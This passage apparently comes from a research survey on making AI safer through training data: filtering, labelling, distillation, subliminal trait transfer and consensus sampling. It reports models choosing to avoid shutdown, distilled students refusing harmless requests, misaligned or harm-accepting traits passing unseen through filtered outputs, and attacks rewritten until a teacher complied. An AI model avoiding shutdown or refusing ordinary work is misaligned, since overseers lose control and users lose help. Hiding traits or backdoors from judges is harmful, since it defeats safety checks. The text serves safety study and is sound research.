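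When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the judge's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A poor judge could still work if it was set to remove anything doubtful. In the earlier example, catching 99% of unsafe items while discarding 40% of safe ones would cut the unsafe share to about 0.09%. Larger models could relearn most of the harmless knowledge lost to filtering from the data that remained, but heavier filtering still reduced their general performance.

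Removing many harmless documents along with the unsafe ones may hurt a model's performance more than it seems. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. This result is about how low-quality text affects performance, not about harmful text, but a safety filter that discards many harmless documents also loses some of this benefit.

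### Learners that have never seen the harm

Removal has a different drawback when the harm is a way of behaving, because the learner may not learn to recognize or avoid that behavior. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. Zhou and Li's grid-world learner, trained only on safe runs, failed to avoid the unsafe cells.

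Training on toxic examples may even help developers make a model less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which adjusts the internal signals linked to toxicity while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

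| | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic data started out worse but ended up better. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's, so the last row overstates its advantage. But medium steering lowered its score to 8.2 and did about as much damage as strong steering did to the clean model, which still scored 19.8. Li and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained on few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With steering, the benefit shrank once toxic text exceeded 10% of the training data.

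Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that removing unsafe text could make a model comply more often with harmful requests. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (least safe) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave all the models ordinary safety training, and afterwards fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems.

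| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of ordinary information, so ignorance of harm may not fully explain the rise to 43.8%. Just after safety training, the models that Maini and colleagues tested complied with almost no harmful requests, whether or not their pretraining had included the safety measures. The difference between them became visible only after the maths training.

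### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for these conflicting results. Technical facts are precise and come from few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Toxicity and willingness to help with a crime don't require precise knowledge. A model can learn every word of an insult from polite text, and following instructions is much the same skill whether or not the instructions are harmful.

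The image experiment fits this explanation fairly well. As the share of unsafe training images rose, the generator produced more nudity and sexual content, which depend on knowing what particular things look like. How often it produced images of hate or humiliation, which depend more on context, had no clear relationship with the training data.

Rathi and Radford's models also show that a learner can refuse to discuss a subject it knows little about. After training to refuse medical questions, the models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. They probably only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. They were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they might be able to refuse all of medicine but struggle to refuse only its dangerous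 parts. Document filtering worked badly even for refusing all of medicine, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Removing material from pretraining data can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge, at least when the behaviour is tied to a subject that a filter can find. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked each to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Removing most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another.

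Adding good examples worked even better. When the model trained on all the original text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, the rates fell to 9% and 6%. Many of these documents covered scenarios from the first set of questions, but none were written for the second, so the model wasn't just repeating answers. After the same safety training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on the original text alone.

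Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra stories about AI behaving badly. It did worse than the unfiltered model before safety training but better afterward. Li and colleagues found the same reversal with toxic text. These tests measure which of two written options a model picks, and it may act differently on real tasks.

### Keeping unsafe examples and labelling them

Labelling bad examples can preserve the information in them without training the learner to imitate them. Korbak and colleagues tried an early version in 2023, conditioning pretraining on scores for how well text matched human preferences. According to Maini and colleagues, this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models with around 100 million parameters.

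If the judge in the filter example labelled items instead of discarding some, the items labelled safe would be the same 860 that the filter would have kept, and 0.6% of them would be unsafe. With unlimited data, a perfect copier asked for items labelled safe would behave as if it had trained on the filtered data. Any advantage of labelling must therefore come from what the learner works out by comparing items labelled safe with those labelled unsafe, such as how to recognise a danger in a situation it hasn't seen.

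That advantage can be large. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through the unsafe text they kept. When the trained model writes, their method looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten text, refusals and articles, this cut the success rate of harmful requests to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the marker appeared only in later fine-tuning. However, the resulting model may be less capable. Maini and colleagues reported no loss on standard tests, but Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, found that it scored substantially lower on general knowledge, common sense and maths than its standard counterpart after the same safety training.

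In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used comments as labels, inserting short first-person reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Each reflection discussed the preceding text in light of a written set of values. The annotated material was half harmful and half harmless, so that the model wouldn't associate the voice in the reflections only with harm. Later training taught the model to answer users in that voice. The resulting models, with up to 3 billion parameters, were better at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training than either an unfiltered model or one that hadn't learned from the harmful documents.

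Minder and colleagues' reflections helped on moral dilemmas only if they appeared from the start of pretraining. The advantage over adding them at the end was about 4 percentage points in the smaller model and 19 in the larger one. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their improvement by adding good examples in the last 10% of training. This may be because their documents described AI systems facing the kinds of choice the test asked about, while Minder and colleagues didn't target the dilemmas.

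Labelling unsafe documents doesn't stop the model from learning the dangerous knowledge in them, so anyone who can remove the safeguards can get at it. For instructions on making a pathogen, filtering is better than labelling, even if it makes the model worse at recognising dangerous questions.

### Choosing good segments from robot data

Robotics teams often have a few recordings from a careful operator and many more from ordinary ones. Whether to pool them depends on where the ordinary operators' mistakes occur. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, proved that if a share η of the recordings comes from the expert, a clone of the pooled data falls short of the expert by at most about

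(1 − η) × (expert's reward − other operators' reward),

plus an error that shrinks as data accumulate. The first part is the gap between the expert and the average recording, which is what a clone of mixed data tends towards, and for some tasks no amount of data removes it. The result is about reward, but it holds equally for a safety cost between 0 and 1 per step.

Pooling other operators' recordings with the expert's does no harm in two special cases. If the other operators are as good as the expert, their recordings provide more good data. If they never visit the expert's states, the clone sees none of their mistakes in the situations where it needs the expert's example. Pooling does harm when the other operators act badly in states that the expert also visits. In tests on simulated walking and running robots with a single expert run, pooling helped when the extra data came from another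 learner's practice and hurt when it contained noisy versions of the expert's own runs.

Reweighting can remove this harm. Each step gets a weight equal to how often the expert takes it, divided by how often it appears in the pooled data. Suppose the careful operator always looks before crossing a driveway, but only 60% of the pooled recordings show this. Looking gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and not looking gets 0, so the clone always looks. In practice a neural network estimates the weights. It has to treat similar steps alike, because if it only memorised the expert's runs, it would give every other step a weight of 0 and the extra data would be useless.

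A learner trained on a perfectly reweighted dataset copies the careful operator, including that operator's mistakes. It also misses good behaviour that the careful operator never needed to show, such as recovering after drifting towards the kerb. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, therefore select steps by where they lead. They train a network to recognise states like those in the expert's runs and use it to find such states in the mixed recordings. They then keep the steps that led to those states, even if the expert never did anything similar, and train a weighted clone on these steps and the expert's own.

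This method beat its rivals on 20 of 21 simulated tasks, often scoring two to five times as high. The scores measure performance, not safety, although a robot needs examples of recovery when copying errors start to compound. However, the selection rule doesn't depend on what happens during the recovery. If an ordinary operator cuts across a driveway without looking and rejoins the pavement where the careful operator usually drives, the method can keep that crossing as a good example.

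## Can a model trained on another model's outputs be safer than that model?

When the demonstrator is a language model, developers can filter its existing answers, but they can also ask it for more answers, give it extra instructions or have it grade another model's work. Each of these three additional methods can make the learner safer than the model it learns from. But training on answers that contain nothing harmful can still give the learner a willingness to accept harm, and a filter that inspects the answers won't detect it.

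Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or scores of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to get a small, cheap model that does much of what a large one can.

### What a student copies

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them. This is behaviour cloning with a model as the demonstrator. Another kind uses the teacher's probabilities. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the standard loss as

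(1 − α) · H(y, s) + α · KL(t ‖ s),

where t and s are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to each possible output. H measures how badly the student predicts the correct label y, and α sets how much the training relies on the teacher. If the teacher gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, one written answer probably won't reveal this, but the probabilities will. With α = 1, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, dangerous answers included.

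In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. As with DAgger, the student gets guidance in the situations it reaches, so its copying errors compound less.

It's hard to tell how much a student model learns from its teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained over 4,000 networks on images, sound and text, including students of a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability. The fake teacher often produced the biggest gains in accuracy, so a student's improvement doesn't show that it learned anything from its teacher. When students did come to resemble a real teacher, their agreement with it often grew more on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Some of this is expected, because two good models already agree on most of the questions they get right. Still, much of what a student learns from a particular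 teacher may be that teacher's errors.

### Instructions that only the teacher sees

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of dangerous requests, but to only 5% when its prompt includes a set of safety rules. Developers can use the model with the rules as the teacher, and train a student, the same model without the rules, to answer as the teacher does. If this distillation works perfectly, the student gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests with no rules in its prompt. It is then much safer than the original model without the rules, but no safer than the teacher.

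Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, report students that did better than this. They started from a method in which the teacher's prompt encourages refusal, and found two problems with it. The prompt changes the teacher's wording as well as its caution, so most of the differences between teacher and student have nothing to do with safety. Also, the further the student gets into a harmful answer, the less often the teacher can bring it to a safe ending. EOPSA deals with both problems:

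1. The student begins to answer a dangerous request.
2. At each token, a program compares the student's most probable next token with the teacher's.
3. It keeps the positions where the difference concerns safety, such as where the teacher would turn the answer around with "But" or "Wait", or would write "check" where the student would write "make".
4. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at those positions only, which are about 2% of the total.
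5. Each answer stops at the longest of three lengths from which the teacher can still reach a safe ending at least 75% of the time. In one run this limit was 128 tokens at first and 1,024 after 50 training steps.

| Model | Dangerous requests handled safely, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4%, 91.2% | 0.2%, 6.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4%, 98.1% | 1.2%, 6.2% |
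| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.2%, 96.1% | 1.4%, 14.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.0%, 99.7% | 1.4%, 7.4% |

The smallest student's safety improved 137% as much as its teacher's, and the 4B student's improved 103% as much. If both improvements are measured from the original model's score, the teachers scored about 81% and 97%. The smallest student therefore clearly passed its teacher, but the 4B student's lead is less than one percentage point and could be due to chance.

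Liu and colleagues suggest that the student learned the teacher's shift towards refusal but not its hesitations. This is possible because the student trains only on selected tokens, so it isn't trained to copy the teacher's lapses elsewhere. The choice of tokens also matters. In a test on the smallest model, with about 2% of tokens and a fixed length, the safety score was 80.4% with random tokens, 85.3% with the tokens on which the two models differed most, and 90.0% with the safety-related ones. But the students also refused more harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from general caution.

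A student that becomes safer than its teacher could serve as the next teacher. Liu and colleagues tried this by replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps, without the token selection or the length limit. The safety score rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the average score on reasoning tests fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

### When the student becomes too cautious

The same approach can produce a student that is safe mainly because it says very little. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it on models that answer questions about images, with a constitution (a set of written safety principles) in the teacher's prompt. Judges preferred the student's answers to the original model's 64.5% of the time on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness, where 50% would be a tie. When asked about training elephants for circuses, the original model described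 the methods and explained why they are cruel. The student said it couldn't help, then briefly summarized the objections.

Wen and colleagues trace this to the teacher, whose answers became shorter and more alike once the constitution was in its prompt. Their training loss, the reverse KL divergence KL(s ‖ t), made the problem worse because it only lightly penalizes a student for dropping some of the teacher's behaviors. Suppose the teacher refuses 60% of the time and gives a careful explanation 40% of the time. A student that always refuses has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Its forward KL, KL(t ‖ s), is infinite because it never gives an explanation. Both are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, but a student that doesn't can end up always refusing far more easily under reverse KL. EOPSA uses forward KL.

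They also offer a geometric explanation, in which safety and expressiveness are two directions inside the model that partly oppose each other. If the two directions have a correlation of −0.5, each unit of movement away from unsafe answers reduces expressiveness by half a unit. They didn't measure the correlation, so this is a sketch of what may be happening.

One approach is to retrain the teacher before the student learns from it. The teacher has the constitution in its prompt and is trained to give its original answers to ordinary requests and safe answers to dangerous ones. Larger models supply the safe answers, and the original model rewrites them in its own style. The new student beat the original model 77.8% of the time on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness.

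This student also outperformed its teacher, but Wen and colleagues tested the teacher without the constitution in its prompt. The comparison shows that the student no longer needs the principles in its prompt, but it doesn't show that the student is safer than the teacher was while teaching with them. Some of the improvement must also have come from the larger models rather than the principles.

### Selecting the teacher's answers

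A student can be safer than its teacher if it trains only on the teacher's safer answers. Unlike with human recordings, we can keep sampling the teacher until it gives a safe answer. If the teacher answers a question safely only 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one safe answer.

The judge has to be very accurate, though. If it catches 90% of unsafe answers and keeps every safe one, 29% of the answers it keeps for that question will still be unsafe. A filter leaves the largest share of unsafe answers on questions where the teacher usually fails, which is also where the student needs the most help.

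Results from the same safety data can vary widely between papers. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 safety examples written by a powerful model and filtered by a judge. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek model on it, attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded 1.5% of the time. When Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on STAR-1 in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time. The two papers' figures already differed before this training, at 37% and 80%. Differences in training and testing can evidently matter more than the choice of method, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

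Shen and colleagues got more useful responses from a fallible teacher by asking it to analyse attacks that had succeeded against it. An attacking program rewrote 1,000 harmful requests until the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, complied with every one. They then showed the teacher each successful prompt and asked it to identify the hidden aim, explain how the wording disguised it, work out a defence and then refuse. They trained the student on these responses.

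| What the student trained on | Average success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% |
| The teacher's refusals only | 62.6% |
| Refusals and explanations with one of the three parts missing | 30.1–33.8% |
| Refusals and full explanations | 6.7% |

So a teacher can help train a student on prompts that have just defeated the teacher. The student may also have become harder to attack than the teacher. The attacking program succeeded against the student 18% of the time and against the teacher almost every time, but the two were tested on different sets of requests.

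A stronger teacher probably helps, but strength alone doesn't explain these results. In the same comparison, attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time after training with ThinkSafe, a method in which a model writes its own safety examples. That is much worse than the 6.7% for Shen and colleagues' method, but they also used harder prompts and asked for explanations. Attacks succeeded even more often after training on two datasets written by powerful outside models, at 46.9% for STAR-1 and 70.5% for SafeChain.

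### Preferences hidden in numbers

All these methods assume that a judge can see what is wrong with a teacher's output. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) showed that this assumption can fail. In their main experiment, as summarised in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher whose prompt said that it loved owls wrote sequences of numbers. The student, a copy of the same original model, was trained on these numbers after a filter had removed any reference to the trait. It then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

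The effect occurs with harmful traits as well as harmless preferences. When the teacher was a model trained to misbehave broadly, its students also became misaligned, even though the filter had removed numbers with bad associations. Code and worked maths solutions can also carry traits.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, provided both started from the same model. To see why, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount d.

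1. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight.
2. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by Δ = ηJᵀJd.
3. The overlap between this change and d is d · Δ = η‖Jd‖², which is never negative.

The content of the input doesn't matter. But the argument would fail if the teacher and student started from different models, because Jd would no longer describe the difference between their outputs.

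The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. Suppose one weight controls number-writing and another controls love of owls, and both weights are 1 higher in the teacher than in the student. If J = (1, −0.1) for some input, then Jd = 0.9 and the step is η(0.9, −0.09). This step moves the student towards the teacher overall, but slightly away from loving owls.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can pass a preference from one model to another when their meaning is fixed. A version of GPT-4.1 nano told to love dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other things. Another model discarded every paraphrase that it scored at 0.95 or below for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Student models trained on the rest chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than those whose teacher had no such instruction. When the original sentences insulted dolphins,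 the difference was still 18.1 points. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on training with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. This common method saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on to them. The rank of the add-on limits how complicated a change it can make. In their experiments, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened or disappeared at much lower or higher ranks, and it was absent when they trained all the weights.

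The effect also depended on the prompt. One student was trained with the standard opening prompt for Qwen models. Wolves were the favourite animal in 50.4% of its answers when it was tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with no opening prompt. Switching off the add-on at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal signals in a consistent direction, and that training a student on numbers the teacher writes shifts the student's signals in nearly the same direction. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead gave the original model the shift without the instruction, students trained on its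 numbers acquired the preference.

This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Shifting the model's signals directly failed to make four of 16 animals its favourite, and a preference for any of those four also failed to transfer through numbers. The same shift affects unrelated text, such as which numbers a model prefers, and these side effects differ between models. A different model is therefore unlikely to recover the preference from the numbers.

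### Learning to accept harm from correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a teacher's tendency to accept or avoid harm can pass to students built on different models. They began with Qwen3-32B and 22 written scenarios, each ending in a choice between accepting and avoiding harm. They trained one version of the model towards accepting harm and another towards avoiding it. The two versions were about equally good at general knowledge and about equally likely to refuse harmful requests.

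Both versions and the original model then answered thousands of questions on science and technology. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly, with one correct answer from each teacher. The resulting data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They used each teacher's answers to train separate copies of three smaller models: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B.

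The effect was measured with ManagerBench, a test in which a model acting for a company chooses between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm, for the two students with the largest differences.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
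| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students of the two altered teachers differed by 27.7 points when the student model was Qwen2.5-7B and by 23.5 when it was Granite. The Granite result is clearer evidence that the attitude can transfer between model families, because Qwen2.5 is an older model related to the teacher.

A student can be safer than its teacher but less safe than it would have been with a different teacher. The students of the harm-accepting teacher were slightly safer than that teacher, but the same students avoided harm about 15 points more often when the original Qwen3-32B taught them. Comparing the students only with the harm-accepting teacher would miss this difference and suggest that distillation had improved safety.

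The harm-avoiding teacher's students were also less willing to pursue the company's goal in similar scenarios where no one was at risk, so some of their extra safety was general caution.

The effect also appeared in an on-policy version, where the students never saw the teacher's writing and the teacher only scored answers the students wrote themselves. The gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite.

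The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen built the teachers from a Mistral model, and there was hardly any effect with Granite. The teachers' attitudes didn't consistently change how often students complied with openly harmful requests. The harm-accepting teacher's students chose a harmful software tool more often than the harm-avoiding teacher's students when its name made the harm obvious, but the results were mixed when the name sounded innocent. Tang and Yen also deliberately gave the two teachers opposite attitudes, so ordinary teachers would probably produce smaller gaps.

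### Where the findings conflict

Several of these results are compatible, though they look contradictory. Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both found that preferences didn't transfer when they trained all of a student's weights. The theorem allows for that because it gives the direction of one small step, not the size of the effect after thousands of steps. The paraphrase experiment doesn't settle the matter because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains the models.

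Researchers mainly disagree about how much the effect matters in practice. Egan and colleagues describe it as general because they found it in seven new kinds of task. Nief and colleagues call it an unstable way to pass on behaviour. An effect that needs LoRA and a familiar prompt is still a practical concern, because many developers train with LoRA and use the same prompt every time. But these results don't show that a teacher's traits pass into every model trained on its outputs.

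Imprinting is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' explanation of why traits stay within one model. Answers to science questions contain much more meaning than lists of numbers, so they may carry an attitude in a form that different models share, but Tang and Yen didn't test this. They also trained only add-ons to the student models, so it is unknown whether imprinting still occurs when developers train all the weights.

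### Attempts to remove what the student picked up

Checking that every answer is correct and harmless didn't prevent imprinting, so Tang and Yen looked for the tokens that carried it. They gave both teachers the same partial answer and marked each position where the two would continue differently. The tokens at these positions, called divergence tokens, made up about 2% of the answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather".

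Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it noticeably. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the gap shrank mostly because the harm-avoiding teacher's student became less safe. The harm-accepting teacher's student barely changed, from 31.0% to 31.7%, while its Granite student improved from 28.1% to 36.8%. Finding the tokens also requires a second teacher with a different attitude, which developers may not have if they don't know what is wrong with the first.

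The difference also persisted when another model rewrote the answers, in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The rewriter could also influence the student. After training on answers rewritten by Ministral, the Qwen2.5-7B student was less likely to avoid harm than before training, even when the original answers came from the harm-avoiding teacher.

Later safety training helped more. Tang and Yen applied preference training to students of the harm-accepting teacher and of the original one.

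| Student and teacher | Harm avoidance before | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Granite, harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |
| Granite, original | 44.7% | 72.5% |

The harm-accepting teacher's Granite student ended up well above the original Qwen3-32B's 50.6% harm avoidance, so a bad teacher doesn't make a student permanently unsafe. But each student did worse than an otherwise identical one with a better teacher. Granite also became less likely to pursue its goal when nobody was at risk. Fine-tuning on safety examples without comparisons cut harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% in all four students.

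Egan and colleagues propose a defence for developers who don't know which trait to look for. One teacher generates several datasets on different subjects, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same student. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, whereas skills should vary with the subject. Their method looks for changes that are large compared with how much they vary, using the estimate

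u ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. If a trait has an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01, it gets a weight of 100. A coding skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 gets only 0.4. Developers can exaggerate the resulting change to see what it does to the student's behaviour, then remove it if it is harmful.

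In tests with animal preferences, the method recovered the hidden preference and suppressed it with almost no effect on the students' other work. But it always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, and it can fail if the trait is useful for the tasks. Egan and colleagues studied students that share their teacher's starting point, so the method may not work on a trait that passes from one model family to another.

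Testing the teacher before using its answers, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, may be simpler, but the test has to measure the right thing. HarmBench attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher and 5.0% of the time against the harm-avoiding one, so a developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to prefer either.

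## Can agreement between several sources remove dangers that some of them carry?

A developer who can't tell which of several sources is harmful can still remove a danger by requiring the sources to agree, because they probably don't all carry the same one. Averaging the sources would only dilute a danger that one of them carries. Requiring agreement can make the combination safe even if every source is dangerous in a different way. But it also removes good behaviour that the sources don't share, and sometimes it leaves no answer at all.

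### Diluting a danger and vetoing it

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) give a clean example in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Suppose one model reproduces a memorised text half the time, and a second model reproduces a different memorised text half the time. Otherwise they behave identically and harmlessly. If we pick a model at random for each request, half of the answers are still memorised text. Sampling at low temperature, which acts as an implicit vote, could make this worse, because the two memorised texts may be the most common single answers.

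A combined model can give each answer the lower of the two source models' probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Each memorised text gets 0, because the model that didn't memorise it never produces it. The combined model therefore reproduces neither text, although each source model reproduces its memorised text half the time.

Real models seldom give any answer a probability of exactly 0, so the result depends on how we combine their probabilities. Suppose a harmful answer starts with a probability of 1%, one source's data raises it to 9%, and another's leaves it at 1%. The ordinary average is 5%, the geometric average is at least 3% after rescaling, and taking the lower value gives 1% before rescaling. A common safeguard penalises a model for moving away from several reference models. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Defense via Consensus* that this penalty alone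 produces either the ordinary or the geometric average, depending on the direction of the KL divergence, so some of the increase remains in both cases.

Vyas and colleagues also tried a veto on an image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to the training data, with each picture's copies in a different half. They then trained one model on each half and a third on all the data. The third model often reproduced both pictures. They rejected any image to which the third model assigned a much higher probability than at least one of the other two did. None of 2,000 accepted images reproduced either picture, and the test rejected only 3.5% of images.

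All of this relies on the sources sharing some safe behaviour. Suppose operator A waits at a junction 95% of the time and operator B waits 5% of the time. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each action gives 5% for waiting and 5% for rushing, so the combination waits half the time. A stitching learner would choose to wait because its cost labels show which action is safe. Agreement provides no such information, so it removes behaviour that only one source has, whether that behaviour is cautious or dangerous.

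### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the veto to any number of models, some of which may be hostile. The user supplies k models, a number s of them assumed to be safe (without saying which), and a maximum number of rounds R. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws a complete answer, y, from it.
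2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models would give y.
3. It accepts y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If the models assign an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the two lowest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the algorithm accepts the answer 75% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.3, it accepts the answer about 0.1% of the time.

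A language model can do the second step by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. In a talk about the method, Adam Kalai (2025) points out that people, by contrast, can't look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat. Comparing the models' probabilities can expose harms that inspection misses, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture, because the model that hid the message gives that exact picture a much higher probability than the others do.

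### Why the guarantee holds

The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", and the algorithm does not use the definition. To see why, let f(y) be the average of the probabilities that all k models assign to y, and let g(y) be the average of the s lowest of those probabilities.

1. In each round, the algorithm draws y with probability f(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). The chance that it does both is g(y).
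2. Over R rounds, the chance that it outputs y is therefore at most R · g(y).
3. The s lowest probabilities for y can't have a higher average than those of any fixed group of s models, including the s safest.
4. Adding up over all unsafe answers gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The other models can behave in any way at all, because they can only lower g(y).

### Five models, two of them always unsafe

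Suppose that three of five models give an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time and the other two always do. Picking a model at random carries a risk of about 40%. With s = 3 and R = 10, consensus sampling has a risk of at most 10 × 0.1% = 1%.

Let Z be the chance that a round ends in acceptance, which is the sum of g(y) over all answers. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. If Z = 0.3 and R = 10, this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

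We can tighten the risk bound if we know how often a round accepts an answer. Each round accepts an unsafe answer with probability at most 0.1%, and accepts any answer at all with probability 30%. So at most 0.1/30, or about 0.33%, of accepted answers are unsafe, however many rounds we allow. That is far below 40%, but can still be over three times the risk of each safe model. The two bad models can cause this by giving safe answers a probability of 0, which gets most of them rejected, while giving a high probability to every unsafe answer that the good models occasionally produce. Someone who knew which model was safest would do better to use it alone.

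Choosing s involves a trade-off between tolerating unsafe models and avoiding abstention. If only two of the five models were safe and we set s = 3, the bound would exceed 100%. With s = 1, only one model has to be safe. If each model independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe, at least one of the five would be safe 99.97% of the time, but at least three would be safe only 94.2% of the time. However, with s = 1 a single hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain on everything. Kalai and colleagues' bound on abstention requires a safe majority.

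The guarantee is also weak for common failures. If good models still give a harmful answer 5% of the time, as Adam Kalai suggests today's models might under attack, the bound with R = 10 is 50%. The guarantee is much more useful for harms a good model would almost never cause, such as hiding a message or planting a security hole in a program. To get a backdoor past the algorithm, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. Many prompts that defeat one model's safety training already work on others, so agreement protects less against such prompts.

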